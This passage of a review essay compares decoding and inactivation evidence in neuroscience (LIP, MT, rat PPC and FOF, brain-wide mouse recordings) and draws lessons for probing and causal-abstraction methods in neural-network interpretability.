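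Accuracy stopped improving by about ten dimensions in every area, and often with far fewer. With only three dimensions, the linear decoders did slightly better, probably because the nonlinear ones overfitted. With more dimensions, the two kinds were almost equally accurate. This is good evidence that nonlinear decoding adds little for this variable, probably because the responses on the two types of trial form clusters with different centres but similar shapes. If so, a flat boundary separates them about as well as a curved one. Dinc and colleagues cite earlier recordings from mouse V1 that fit this description.

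The comparison doesn't establish that one area sends this information to another, as Dinc and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the decoders to each area separately, so the results show that a suitable direction exists in response space but don't show whether any receiving area responds to activity along it. In the two-neuron example, a linear decoder can distinguish cats from dogs as well as any nonlinear one, although the receiving neuron can't distinguish them at all. The analysis also used only correct trials, in which the stimulus always matched the mouse's response. A decoder could therefore succeed in one area by using visual activity and in another by using activity related to licking.

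### Different targets and different tasks

A signal in the null space for one target can reach another. In the cat-and-dog example, a second receiving neuron could identify the animal by subtracting the two rates, perhaps through an inhibitory interneuron, while the first neuron responds only to brightness. Byron Yu, who worked on the V1 and V2 study, suggested in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use "Subspace" Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) that each downstream area might have its own communication subspace. An area could then send colour signals to one target and motion signals to another, even if the same neurons carry both.

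The source area can also change which signals reach a target without any change in the synapses between the two areas. Suppose a new task halves the second neuron's rates. A dim cat now produces (8, 2) and a dim dog (4, 4), so the receiving neuron's summed input is 10 for the cat and 8 for the dog, instead of 12 for both, and now distinguishes the animals. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* describes a similar model of the rat's auditory and prefrontal cortex, in which context changes how strongly neurons respond within auditory cortex. Because the researchers built the communication subspace into the model, it shows that the mechanism can work but is weaker evidence that rats use it.

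Experiments in mice indicate that the influence of one brain area on another changes quickly. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced either V1 or the higher visual area LM while recording from the other. The groups of neurons that each area influenced in the other changed within a tenth of a second. LM's influence on V1 changed even faster when the visual stimulus predicted a reward. A decodable signal that has no effect in one task, or at one moment, may therefore have an effect in another.

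These experiments provide causal evidence, which correlations can't. But silencing an area removes all of its activity patterns at once, so it can't easily show which of them the other area depends on.

### Stimulating chosen patterns

To test particular patterns, an experimenter would need to produce a chosen change v in the source area and measure its effect on the target. In the two-neuron example, raising both rates by 2 should raise the receiving neuron's total by 4, while raising the first by 2 and lowering the second by 2 should leave it unchanged. The two changes are equally large, so any difference in their effects must come from their direction in response space. Common input could not produce this difference, because the experimenter decides when each pattern occurs.

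Optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons that contain light-sensitive proteins, can be precise enough to target individual cells. Some patterns, such as the second one in the example, require a way to lower a neuron's firing rate as well as a way to excite cells.

Dinc and colleagues used an artificial network to show why it matters which neurons an experimenter stimulates. They trained the network to remember recent inputs, then added 100 neurons that responded to the contents of this memory but did not help to maintain it. A decoder could have read the memory from either the original or the added neurons, but only disturbing the original ones changed it, even after the researchers added random connections between the two groups. They also cite an experiment in which disturbing neurons disrupted behaviour when the neurons were chosen for their contribution to the network, but not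 when they were chosen for what they responded to.

They predict that only a few directions in response space will have meaningful effects on behaviour, even when an area's activity varies in many more. To test this convincingly, experimenters would have to control thousands of neurons separately, which they say will need a new generation of tools. Experimenters would also have to record from the source area during stimulation, because connections between its neurons could turn a pattern that starts in the null space into one that affects the target area, as may happen when preparation leads to movement.

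## What happens to behaviour when a decodable signal is removed?

If an animal relies on a signal in a brain area, silencing part of that area should change its behaviour. In monkeys and rats, however, researchers have silenced areas from which they could decode an animal's coming choice and found almost no effect on its choices. Later experiments found effects that faded within hours or depended on where the stimulus was, so the absence of an effect is hard to interpret.

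### Evidence that builds up in LIP

In the random-dot motion task, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together to one side while the rest appear at random places. The monkey reports the direction with a saccade, a quick eye movement, to one of two targets. The task is easy when half of the dots move together, but the monkey is close to guessing when only 3% do.

Because the motion at any single moment is unreliable, a good strategy is to add up the evidence over time. Suppose the motion in five successive moments favours the right by 2, −1, 1, 3 and −2 units. The running total goes 2, 1, 2, 5, 3, so the monkey should look right. Neurons in area MT respond to the motion at each moment, while neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, behave more like the running total. Each LIP neuron responds when the monkey is about to look at a particular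 part of the visual field. If that part contains one of the targets, the neuron's firing rate rises when the evidence favours that target and falls when it favours the other. The rate changes faster when the motion is stronger.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, confirmed this pattern in two monkeys. They also measured choice probability, the chance that a neuron fires more on a random trial that ended in one choice than on a random trial that ended in the other, for the same stimulus. It averaged 0.54 for MT neurons and 0.70 for LIP neurons, where 0.5 is chance. If the neurons' noise were Gaussian and independent, a linear readout would predict the monkey's choice on about 88% of trials from ten typical LIP neurons and about 59% from ten typical MT neurons.

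The comparison favours LIP partly because of timing. According to the paper's methods, the researchers counted MT spikes while the dots were moving but LIP spikes in a 400-millisecond window shortly before the saccade. By then the monkey had probably decided, and LIP neurons respond to planned eye movements.

### Silencing MT and LIP

Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing but spares nerve fibres passing through the area, where they had found the strongest signals. They used an electrode array at least a millimetre away to confirm that the neurons fell silent. They estimated that each injection into LIP silenced neurons within a radius of at least 2.5 mm.

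They described the monkeys' choices with the curve

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

where x is the strength of motion towards one target and P is the probability of choosing it. The slope β is the monkey's sensitivity to motion. The midpoint α is its bias, the motion strength at which it chooses both targets equally often. The last row of the table applies the change in β to motion that an unbiased monkey would normally judge correctly 90% of the time.

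| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Fall in sensitivity | 68.5% | 3.7%, not significant |
| Accuracy after silencing, if normally 90% | 67% | 89% |

Silencing LIP did not measurably change the monkeys' bias either. The monkeys could therefore apparently do without the area whose activity best predicted their choices. The LIP results rule out a large loss of sensitivity but are compatible with a true loss of up to roughly 9%.

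Several controls support the contrast. When the researchers moved the motion outside the part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons covered, performance recovered, so the impairment was not due to drowsiness from the drug. To check that the LIP injections worked, they flashed two targets and let the monkey look at either. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by about 9% and made saccades to that side less accurate. In six more sessions, they placed both targets on the affected side, which should have made the monkeys rely on the silenced hemisphere, but silencing LIP still had no clear effect on motion judgements.

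Katz and colleagues suggested that LIP's signals may come from feedback or from long training on the task. They also left open that LIP contributes together with other areas that are sufficient without it. Feedback would fit the earlier finding that neurons can be correlated with choices they don't influence. To separate these possibilities, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice-related signals in MT and V4 before and after inactivation silences local spikes. These signals are slow electrical fluctuations that electrodes can still detect when nearby neurons stop firing. Any choice-related part that remains after the silencing can't come from those neurons' spikes.

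### Rats that count clicks

Carlos Brody's laboratory found a similar dissociation in rats. A rat keeps its nose in a central port while clicks play from speakers on its left and right for up to a second. It then moves to the port on the side that played more clicks. The difference between the two counts is the accumulated evidence, and the experimenters know exactly when each click changed it.

Hanks, Kopec and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct relationships of parietal and prefrontal cortices to evidence accumulation*, recorded from the posterior parietal cortex (PPC) and the frontal orienting fields (FOF), a region that helps to plan turning movements. Signals in both regions ramped up with the evidence, but PPC neurons followed the running total in a graded way, while FOF neurons mostly indicated which side had more evidence. A decoder could therefore extract more information about the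 strength of the evidence from PPC.

Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, silenced FOF and PPC with muscimol in 14 rats. When FOF was silenced in one hemisphere, accuracy was 52 percentage points lower on trials where the correct port was on the opposite side than on trials where it was on the same side. For PPC the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant. Silencing PPC in both hemispheres lowered accuracy by 3.6%, compared with 10.3% for FOF at half the dose. Neither region was necessary for following a light to the correct port, so the FOF result was not a general failure of movement.

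Silencing FOF on one side made the rats behave as if they reversed about half of their decisions to go to the opposite side, however strong the evidence was. On trials where a rat would normally choose that side 90% of the time, it did so only about 43% of the time. If silencing had made the rats hear the clicks on one side as weaker, their choices on very easy trials should have been nearly normal. Erlich and colleagues concluded that FOF helps turn accumulated evidence into a response, rather than accumulating it. Hanks and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by silencing FOF with light at different moments. Behaviour changed only when the silencing came at the end of the clicks.

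Two further results show that PPC can affect choices. When rats could collect a reward from either port, silencing PPC on one side increased their choices of the port on that side by 26 percentage points. In the clicks task, silencing PPC on one side produced a 15% bias when FOF was already silenced in both hemispheres. Erlich and colleagues suggest that PPC has a weak influence on these decisions that FOF normally overrides, which would hide the influence when PPC alone is silenced.

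The accumulated evidence must be available somewhere else. *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* reports that rats need the front part of the dorsal striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, to do the clicks task normally. Whether rodents need PPC may also depend on the sense involved. According to *Task-dependent representations of stimulus and choice in mouse parietal cortex*, several groups have found that rodents need PPC for visual decisions, although it plays a minimal role in simple auditory ones. Erlich's group cautioned that some of the visual deficits could come from muscimol spreading into the visual areas next to PPC.

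### Where the stimulus is

In the main LIP experiment, one of the saccade targets was in the silenced part of the visual field, but the motion was not. This tests whether LIP is needed to decide where to look, but it is a much weaker test of whether LIP helps to judge the motion itself. Katz's group noted that nobody had yet silenced LIP with the motion inside the affected field.

Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, silenced LIP with either the stimulus or the response targets in the affected part of the visual field. Silencing impaired decisions in both cases, but more when the stimulus was in the affected part. They concluded that LIP does contribute to decisions, and that it is more important for evaluating what the monkey sees than for planning the response. Related work by Freedman's group, summarised in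 *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, found that LIP neurons also reflect a stimulus's category when monkeys respond with their hands.

This result undermines the broader conclusion that LIP has no causal role in perceptual decisions, though it is compatible with the weak effects that Katz's group found with the targets in the affected field. A decoder fitted to LIP could recover the motion category or the planned saccade, and the two signals may matter to different degrees.

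### An effect that fades

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier studies had silenced too little of LIP and analysed the data in a way that could hide short-lived effects. They mapped the neurons that stay active while a monkey plans a saccade, and found them across 6 to 10 mm of cortex from front to back. They then silenced about one and a half times the volume that the earlier studies had.

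Two of the four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the researchers used a virus to give LIP neurons a receptor that silences them when the monkey receives the drug clozapine. In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before.

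The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons remained silent. It also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys that received muscimol. In sessions with a clear early bias, the monkeys initially chose correctly on about 60% of trials when the correct target was on the affected side, and on 80 to 100% when it was on the other side. Selecting sessions by their early bias probably exaggerates the fading a little, since a bias that is large partly by chance tends to shrink later. But the first-session results don't depend on this selection.

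The deficit was mostly a bias rather than a loss of sensitivity, which makes sense if the brain compares the two hemispheres. Suppose the left LIP fires at 10 + m and the right LIP at 10 − m, where m is the strength of rightward motion, and the monkey looks right when the left LIP fires more. The difference is 2m, so the monkey looks right when m is above 0. If a drug halves the left LIP's output, the difference becomes 1.5m − 5, and the monkey looks right only when m is above about 3.3. It can still distinguish the two directions, but it looks right only when the rightward motion is strong.

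Fading within a session doesn't fully explain why Katz's group found no bias. A bias of 30 percentage points that declined steadily to zero over 500 trials would still average about 18 points over 409 trials, the study's median session length. Katz's group also looked for changes within and across sessions and found no sign of compensation. In 13 of the 21 LIP sessions, they tested the monkeys while the muscimol was still going in. Jeurissen and colleagues more plausibly suggest that the smaller injections in Katz's study left enough of LIP working to weaken any effect and speed up compensation. They also suspect that the more conspicuous motion in that study gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time.

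Stimulating LIP neurons, the opposite manipulation, also suggests some causal role. In 2006 Timothy Hanks, Jochen Ditterich and Michael Shadlen did this electrically and found a small bias towards the target those neurons represented. However, electrical stimulation can also activate fibres from other areas, so the effect may not have come from LIP itself.

LIP seems to influence perceptual decisions, though less than the original recordings suggested and more than the 2016 result suggested. Monkeys can still make these decisions well without a large part of it.

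### Training can change which area matters

Liu D. Liu and Christopher Pack (2017) found that silencing MT could severely impair monkeys' judgements of motion or have little detectable effect, depending on their recent training. Monkeys that had practised with moving gratings could still judge them almost normally when MT was silenced. After the monkeys practised with random dots, silencing MT impaired their judgements of gratings too. Liu and Pack proposed that training had changed whether motion was read out from MT or from earlier visual areas.

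Syed Chowdhury and Gregory DeAngelis (2008) found that silencing MT impaired monkeys' judgements of coarse differences in depth, but not after the monkeys had learned to judge fine differences. The MT neurons were about as sensitive to depth after this training as before. A linear readout of depth from MT would therefore have worked about equally well before and after training, although the monkeys apparently depended on MT only before it.

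Similar evidence comes from people, in whom researchers can briefly disrupt part of the brain with magnetic pulses applied to the scalp. *Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning* describes experiments in which disrupting the human counterpart of MT and its neighbours impaired judgements of noisy motion, while disrupting another visual area, V3A, impaired judgements of noise-free motion. After people had trained on noise-free motion, disrupting V3A impaired both kinds of judgement, and disrupting the MT region no longer impaired judgements of noisy motion.

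Most inactivation studies test animals after months of practice on one task, so they show what a highly trained brain needs for that task. This may differ from what it needed early in training or would need outside the laboratory.

### Why the absence of an effect can mislead

An animal can use a signal in one brain area without needing it, because other areas may hold copies. Suppose a decision averages two areas that each support a d′ of 2. If their noise is independent, the animal is right 92% of the time with both areas and 84% with one. If they share all their noise, the animal is right 84% of the time either way, so silencing one area has no effect on accuracy even though both contribute equally to the decision.

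Silencing two areas together can reveal redundancy between them. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a review of ways to interfere with brain activity, reports that permanent damage to either area impairs saccades only temporarily, but damage to both impairs them persistently.

Compensation occurs when the brain changes how it does the task after the damage. Jeurissen's group observed this over hundreds of trials and over days, and they cite a study of MT in which it happened within a single trial. An animal tested too late may perform normally even if it previously relied on the silenced area for the task.

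The third problem is incomplete silencing. A sphere 5 mm across covers only part of the LIP region that Jeurissen's group mapped, and the neurons that remain active may be enough to support the behaviour. Suppose a readout averages 1,000 similar neurons with noise correlations of 0.1. Silencing 900 of them would reduce its sensitivity by only about 4%, if it adjusts its threshold for the lower total input. MT is easier to silence for a particular stimulus because neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are close together. LIP's map of the visual field is less precise, which weakens the comparison between the two areas even when both receive the same drug.

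Some evidence suggests that incomplete silencing does not explain the rat results. Very large doses of muscimol in PPC, up to 2,500 nanograms, still had little effect on performance in the clicks task, while larger doses in FOF produced larger biases. But Erlich's group could not rule out that a few neurons at the edge of PPC had stayed active and were enough to support the task.

### Why an effect can mislead

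Silencing an area can impair behaviour even if the area does not contain the signal that guides the behaviour. Suppose a downstream neuron fires when its total input exceeds 12. Area A gives it a constant input of 6, and area B gives it 8 when the correct answer is "right" and 5 when it is "left". The totals are 14 and 11, so the neuron fires only for "right". Without area A, the totals are 8 and 5, and the neuron never fires. The animal needs area A to choose correctly, although all the information about the answer comes from area B.

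Area A might also contain a copy of the answer in a pattern that has no effect on the downstream neuron, because it lies in the null space of the connections between them. A decoder would find the answer in area A, and silencing area A would disrupt the behaviour. Both results would wrongly suggest that the animal reads its answer from area A.

Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that such off-target effects occur in real brains. In rats, temporarily silencing the motor cortex disrupted a learned sequence of movements, although rats with permanent damage to the same region recovered the skill. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing the region Nif badly degraded the birds' song, but the song recovered within days of permanent damage. The silencing had disturbed HVC, a song area that receives input from Nif. After permanent damage to Nif, activity in HVC returned to normal over the same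 days as the song, so HVC apparently didn't need specific signals from Nif to produce the song.

Both methods have weaknesses, since permanent damage leaves time for compensation and temporary silencing can disturb other areas before they adjust. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, a review of memory research, warns that disruptions on both timescales may bring other circuits into use. In one experiment it describes, silencing a group of hippocampal neurons in mice made previously inactive neurons start firing.

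Researchers can look for off-target effects by recording from other brain areas during silencing. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, they silenced part of the superior colliculus on one side and recorded from LIP in half of the experiments. They also fitted a model to the monkeys' choices and reaction times, as Erlich's group had done with choices alone. During silencing, the monkeys needed about 32% more evidence before choosing the affected side. A specific change like this is better evidence for a particular role than a general drop in accuracy, which many kinds of disruption can cause.

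### Choice signals across the whole brain

The gap between decodable and necessary signals matters more because choice signals are widespread in the brain. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that runs the same experiment in many laboratories, has shown this with a task in which a mouse sees a pattern on one side of a screen and turns a small wheel to bring it to the centre. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) present the recordings in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, which reuses the data, reports that they cover 279 brain areas in 139 mice. Signals about the visual pattern at first appeared mainly in the classical visual areas, while activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere.

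If nearly every area carries information about the choice, decoding the choice from one more area is little evidence that this area helps to make it. The timing of the activity also matters. *Decoding decision-making behavior from sparse neural spiking activity* predicts mice's choices in the same task from activity during the response phase, when a decoder may be detecting preparation for the movement or the movement itself.

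Peter Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2021) used a similar wheel task, in which mice judged the contrast of visual patterns. They recorded activity across the upper surface of the cortex and used light to silence one small site at a time. Activity related to movement was widespread, but silencing biased choices only in the visual cortex and the secondary motor cortex. The effect was larger at sites that carried more information about the stimulus, and it was strongest at about the time when that information was most decodable. In this case, decoding the stimulus was a much better guide to where silencing would affect choices than decoding the movement.

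The result may not apply to every task. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, mice had to compare the numbers of visual cues on their left and right. Silencing different cortical areas disrupted the use of evidence over different periods, and these areas extended well beyond the visual cortex. A task that requires the mouse to remember and combine evidence may depend on more of the cortex than one in which the relevant pattern stays on the screen.

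The brain-wide recordings also include many deep structures that neither inactivation map covers. For most areas with a decodable choice signal, nobody has yet tested whether mice need them for this task.

The table shows what a researcher can conclude from decoding and inactivation together. Here "decodable" means linearly decodable, and "impaired" means that silencing the area makes the animal worse at the task or biases its choices.

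| Result | Example | What a researcher can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable, impaired | Motion direction in MT | The area contributes to the task in animals with this training, and the decoded signal is a good candidate for how | The animal may depend on another signal from the area, or the silencing may have disturbed other areas |
| Decodable, not impaired | Accumulated clicks in rat PPC | The animal can do this task without the silenced neurons | The intact brain may still use the signal, if other areas hold copies, compensate quickly or contain neurons that the drug missed |
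| Not decodable, impaired | Area A above, if it had no copy of the answer | The behaviour depends on the area in some way | The information may be in a nonlinear format or in neurons that nobody recorded, or the area may only provide general support |
| Not decodable, not impaired | An area with no part in the task | Neither test gives a reason to think that the area contributes | Both tests may have missed a contribution, for example from a few unrecorded neurons with a copy elsewhere |

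## What can this debate teach those who interpret artificial neural networks?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain an artificial neural network's behaviour from its internal activity. They often fit linear readouts, called probes, to that activity, but a probe can find information that the network never uses. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, looked to neuroscience for guidance on this problem. Many researchers now change the activity and observe the effect on the output, but they still have to decide what format the information may take, as neuroscientists do when they choose a decoder.

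### Swapping values inside a network

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

To look for the first result inside the network, a researcher picks two inputs. In the base input, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source input, the first pair doesn't match. If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes its first result from the source, both results are "no match" and the answer becomes "yes". The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether its answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

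The network has no labelled place for the first result, so the researcher needs an alignment map. This is an invertible function that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. For example, if two units have activities h1 and h2, the new coordinates could be h1 + h2 and h2 − h1, with the first standing for the variable. This map is a rotation, apart from a change of scale.

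| | Activity (h1, h2) | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Base input | (3, 1) | (4, −2) |
| Source input | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Base with the first coordinate swapped | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |

The network then continues from (2, 0). *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that in a network that had learned the task with two pairs, no sets of individual units matched the algorithm's variables, but a rotation was enough to find the algorithm.

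Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes almost meaningless if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Under fairly mild conditions, such a map can perfectly align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. They also tested language models on completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom met for lunch. Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task, a nonlinear map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

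A useful test must therefore limit which maps are allowed, much as a two-layer model of a neuron needs a limit on its number of branches. Researchers usually require a linear map, most often a rotation.

### Which parts of a transformer read linearly?

In neuroscience, the case for linear decoders depends on what downstream neurons can compute, which is uncertain. In an artificial network, later layers use the representation, and we know exactly what they compute. It makes sense to judge decodability against those computations instead of applying a rule from neuroscience.

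Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of activity for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer adds its results to these vectors. These results come mainly from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately.

| Part | What it does with the activity | Is this linear? |
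|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, before each component | Divides the vector by a measure of its size | No, but it rescales all the units together |
| Queries, keys and values in attention | Computes weighted sums | Yes, after normalisation |
| Attention scores | Multiplies queries by keys | No |
| Attention output | Averages the values, weighted by the scores | Only if the scores stay fixed |
| MLP | Passes weighted sums through a nonlinear function, then adds up the results | No |
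| Final word scores | Computes one weighted sum per possible next token | Yes, after normalisation |

The products in attention matter because they can solve XOR. If each of two tokens has a unit with an activity of 1 or −1, the product of the activities is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ.

An MLP can also solve XOR within a single token. A common choice for its nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If r1 and r2 are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(r1 − r2) + ReLU(r2 − r1) equals 1 when r1 and r2 differ, and 0 otherwise. A linear probe is a reasonable model of what one hidden unit in the MLP can read, but it underestimates what the whole layer can extract.

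So "one step" is as ambiguous here as it is for neurons with active dendrites. Treating all the later layers as one reader would count too much information as explicit, just as treating a person's whole visual system as the retina's reader did. A probe with the same form as one later component is a better compromise, but it can still count too much, because the researcher can choose the probe's weights freely while the real component's weights are fixed.

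Those fixed weights allow a more direct check. If a feature lies along a direction v, a researcher can multiply v by the weights that each later component uses to read the activity. If every product is zero, v lies in the null space of all those weights and can affect the output only slightly, through normalisation. The researcher has to check every later layer, because the vectors pass from layer to layer and a late component can still read what an early one wrote.

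The last step gives the clearest support for linearity. If h is the final activity and u_a is the vector of weights for token a, the model's preference for a over another token b is

ln [P(a) / P(b)] = h · (u_a − u_b)

which is a linear readout of h. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the main theoretical arguments for linear representations rely on this step, so they apply only to the final layer. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

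### The case for linear maps

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in the space of their activity. Lee and colleagues found 11 new papers in 2023 that used the term, and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, but the evidence for particular features is fairly broad. Linear methods applied to the activity of language models have recovered the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning.

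The best argument for linear maps may be that they can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Sutter and colleagues followed a model with 410 million parameters through its training on text. It began to learn to complete sentences with the right name after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached almost perfect accuracy at every stage, even before the model's training began. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

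We would expect this if the linear map measured something about the network and the nonlinear map performed much of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this interpretation but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that even the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the network, so it may have learned part of the task too.

Some apparent failures of linearity come from the choice of labels. Researchers trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and tried to decode the state of the board from its activity. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when the labels were whether a piece was black or white, but 99% when the labels were whether it belonged to the player about to move.

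These results fit together if the network represents "mine" and "yours":

| Player to move | Piece | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

Colour is then an XOR of ownership and whose turn it is, so a linear probe can't recover it from those two variables. A researcher who tested only colour might have concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. The probe did poorly because colour was a convenient variable for the experimenter but not the one the network encodes linearly.

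### Structure that linear maps can miss

Other cases are harder to explain by a bad choice of labels. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store the sequence in layers like those of an onion. The networks encode each symbol's identity in the direction of the activity and its position in the activity's order of magnitude.

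A simplified version has two symbols, s1 and s2, each either 1 or −1, stored along a single line as 10s1 + s2:

| s1 | s2 | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −11 |
| −1 | 1 | −9 |
| 1 | −1 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |

A threshold at zero recovers s1 perfectly, but no threshold recovers s2, because its values alternate along the line. A network can still recover s2 by reading s1 first and subtracting 10s1. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would therefore miss a variable that the network can use easily.

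Circles are a more ambiguous case. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with day k at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). Lee and colleagues list this as a counterexample to the claim that every feature has its own linear direction. Geiger and colleagues call such features multi-dimensional but linear. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

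The disagreement is partly about words. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a unit circle. A readout whose weights are Wednesday's coordinates gives 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. Each day is therefore linearly decodable, although no single direction puts all seven in their circular order. The map can still be linear if a researcher lets the variable occupy two coordinates instead of one. The network can also move three days ahead from any starting day with a fixed linear operation, a rotation of the circle. If the number of days to move varies, the network has to multiply coordinates.

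A network can also learn a fact without storing it as a linear relation. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear function could turn a model's activity for a subject into its activity for a related object. This worked for relations whose two members often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the models had learned both relations well.

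These examples make it hard to defend linearity as a general law. Lee and colleagues argue that the looser claim that some features are linear is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the nonlinear features. They propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim, and whether it concerns how the network forms a representation or how it uses one. This would help neuroscientists too, since a claim that information is explicit "in IT" can hold for one set of images and fail for another.

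### When a linear map finds a variable that isn't there

A linear map can also pass the swapping test for the wrong reason. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with a language model that has an extra unit. The unit records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections. Another unit determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. In this version, with invented numbers, the verb is plural when the second unit is above zero:

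| Sentence | Gender unit | Verb unit | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| First sentence, after a swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The alignment map is the same rotation as before, and the swap replaces the sum of the two units. The sum is 0.5 for the woman's sentence and −1.5 for the man's, so the swap adds 2 to the man's sum. The difference between the units stays the same, so each unit rises by 1 and the verb becomes plural. A researcher who looked only at swaps of this kind might conclude that gender controls the verb, even though the gender unit has no effect in the original network.

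Sutter and colleagues (2026) call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that invertible linear maps can find one whenever some direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another direction steers the output. Rotations can also find one, under stricter conditions.

The paper also reports a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that almost always adds two-digit numbers correctly. When we add 27 and 64, the ones digits make 11, so we carry a one to the tens column. If the model had a variable for this carried one, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which carries nothing, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one.

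The researchers then removed the two dimensions that this map used. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently depended little on the dimensions that could control its answer. Their geometry was also suspicious, because the direction that separated sums with and without a carried one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

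Requiring a linear map therefore excludes some variables that a network does represent and admits some that it doesn't. The 2025 paper advises researchers to decide case by case, using linear maps when they have reason to expect linear features and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. This advice is sensible but leaves much to the researcher's judgment. A random network is a useful control for any choice of map. If the same kind of map does equally well there, its success is little evidence of what training produced.

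### Evidence that a probe doesn't provide

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare neuroscience with interpretability and separate several questions that a successful probe can seem to answer at once:

- Is the right thing to study a single unit, a direction, a circuit or a whole population?
- Does the network use the information?
- What does the component do with it?
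- How do the components depend on one another?
- Which parts of the explanation still hold in other conditions and other networks?

The paper adds that every answer depends on the method of measurement. It offers no new experiments and no rule for choosing an alignment map, but its questions help show why one test is rarely enough.

When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. The map had fitted the names it was trained on, much as a decoder can learn an arbitrary grouping of familiar pictures. Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the trivialisation result on this kind of test. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm under a very contrived map, but they deny that this explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network does with new inputs. For example,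 if a model has a general method for checking whether a price falls between two limits, that method should still work when the price is in Turkish lira.

**Errors.** Suppose the network in the first example gives a wrong answer because it treats two different objects as a match. If the researcher has found the right variable, its value should be "match" on that input. If the value is "no match", the error arises later or the network isn't reading this variable. Researchers should therefore be suspicious of a probe that is highly accurate on inputs the network gets wrong. V4 readouts that outperformed people raised the same suspicion.

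Hu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode grammatical properties they don't need for their task, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much the model's behaviour depends on a property. Researchers can test that dependence directly by removing the information. But a change in behaviour shows only that the removed component matters. To find out what it does, researchers need to predict which later quantities should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same.

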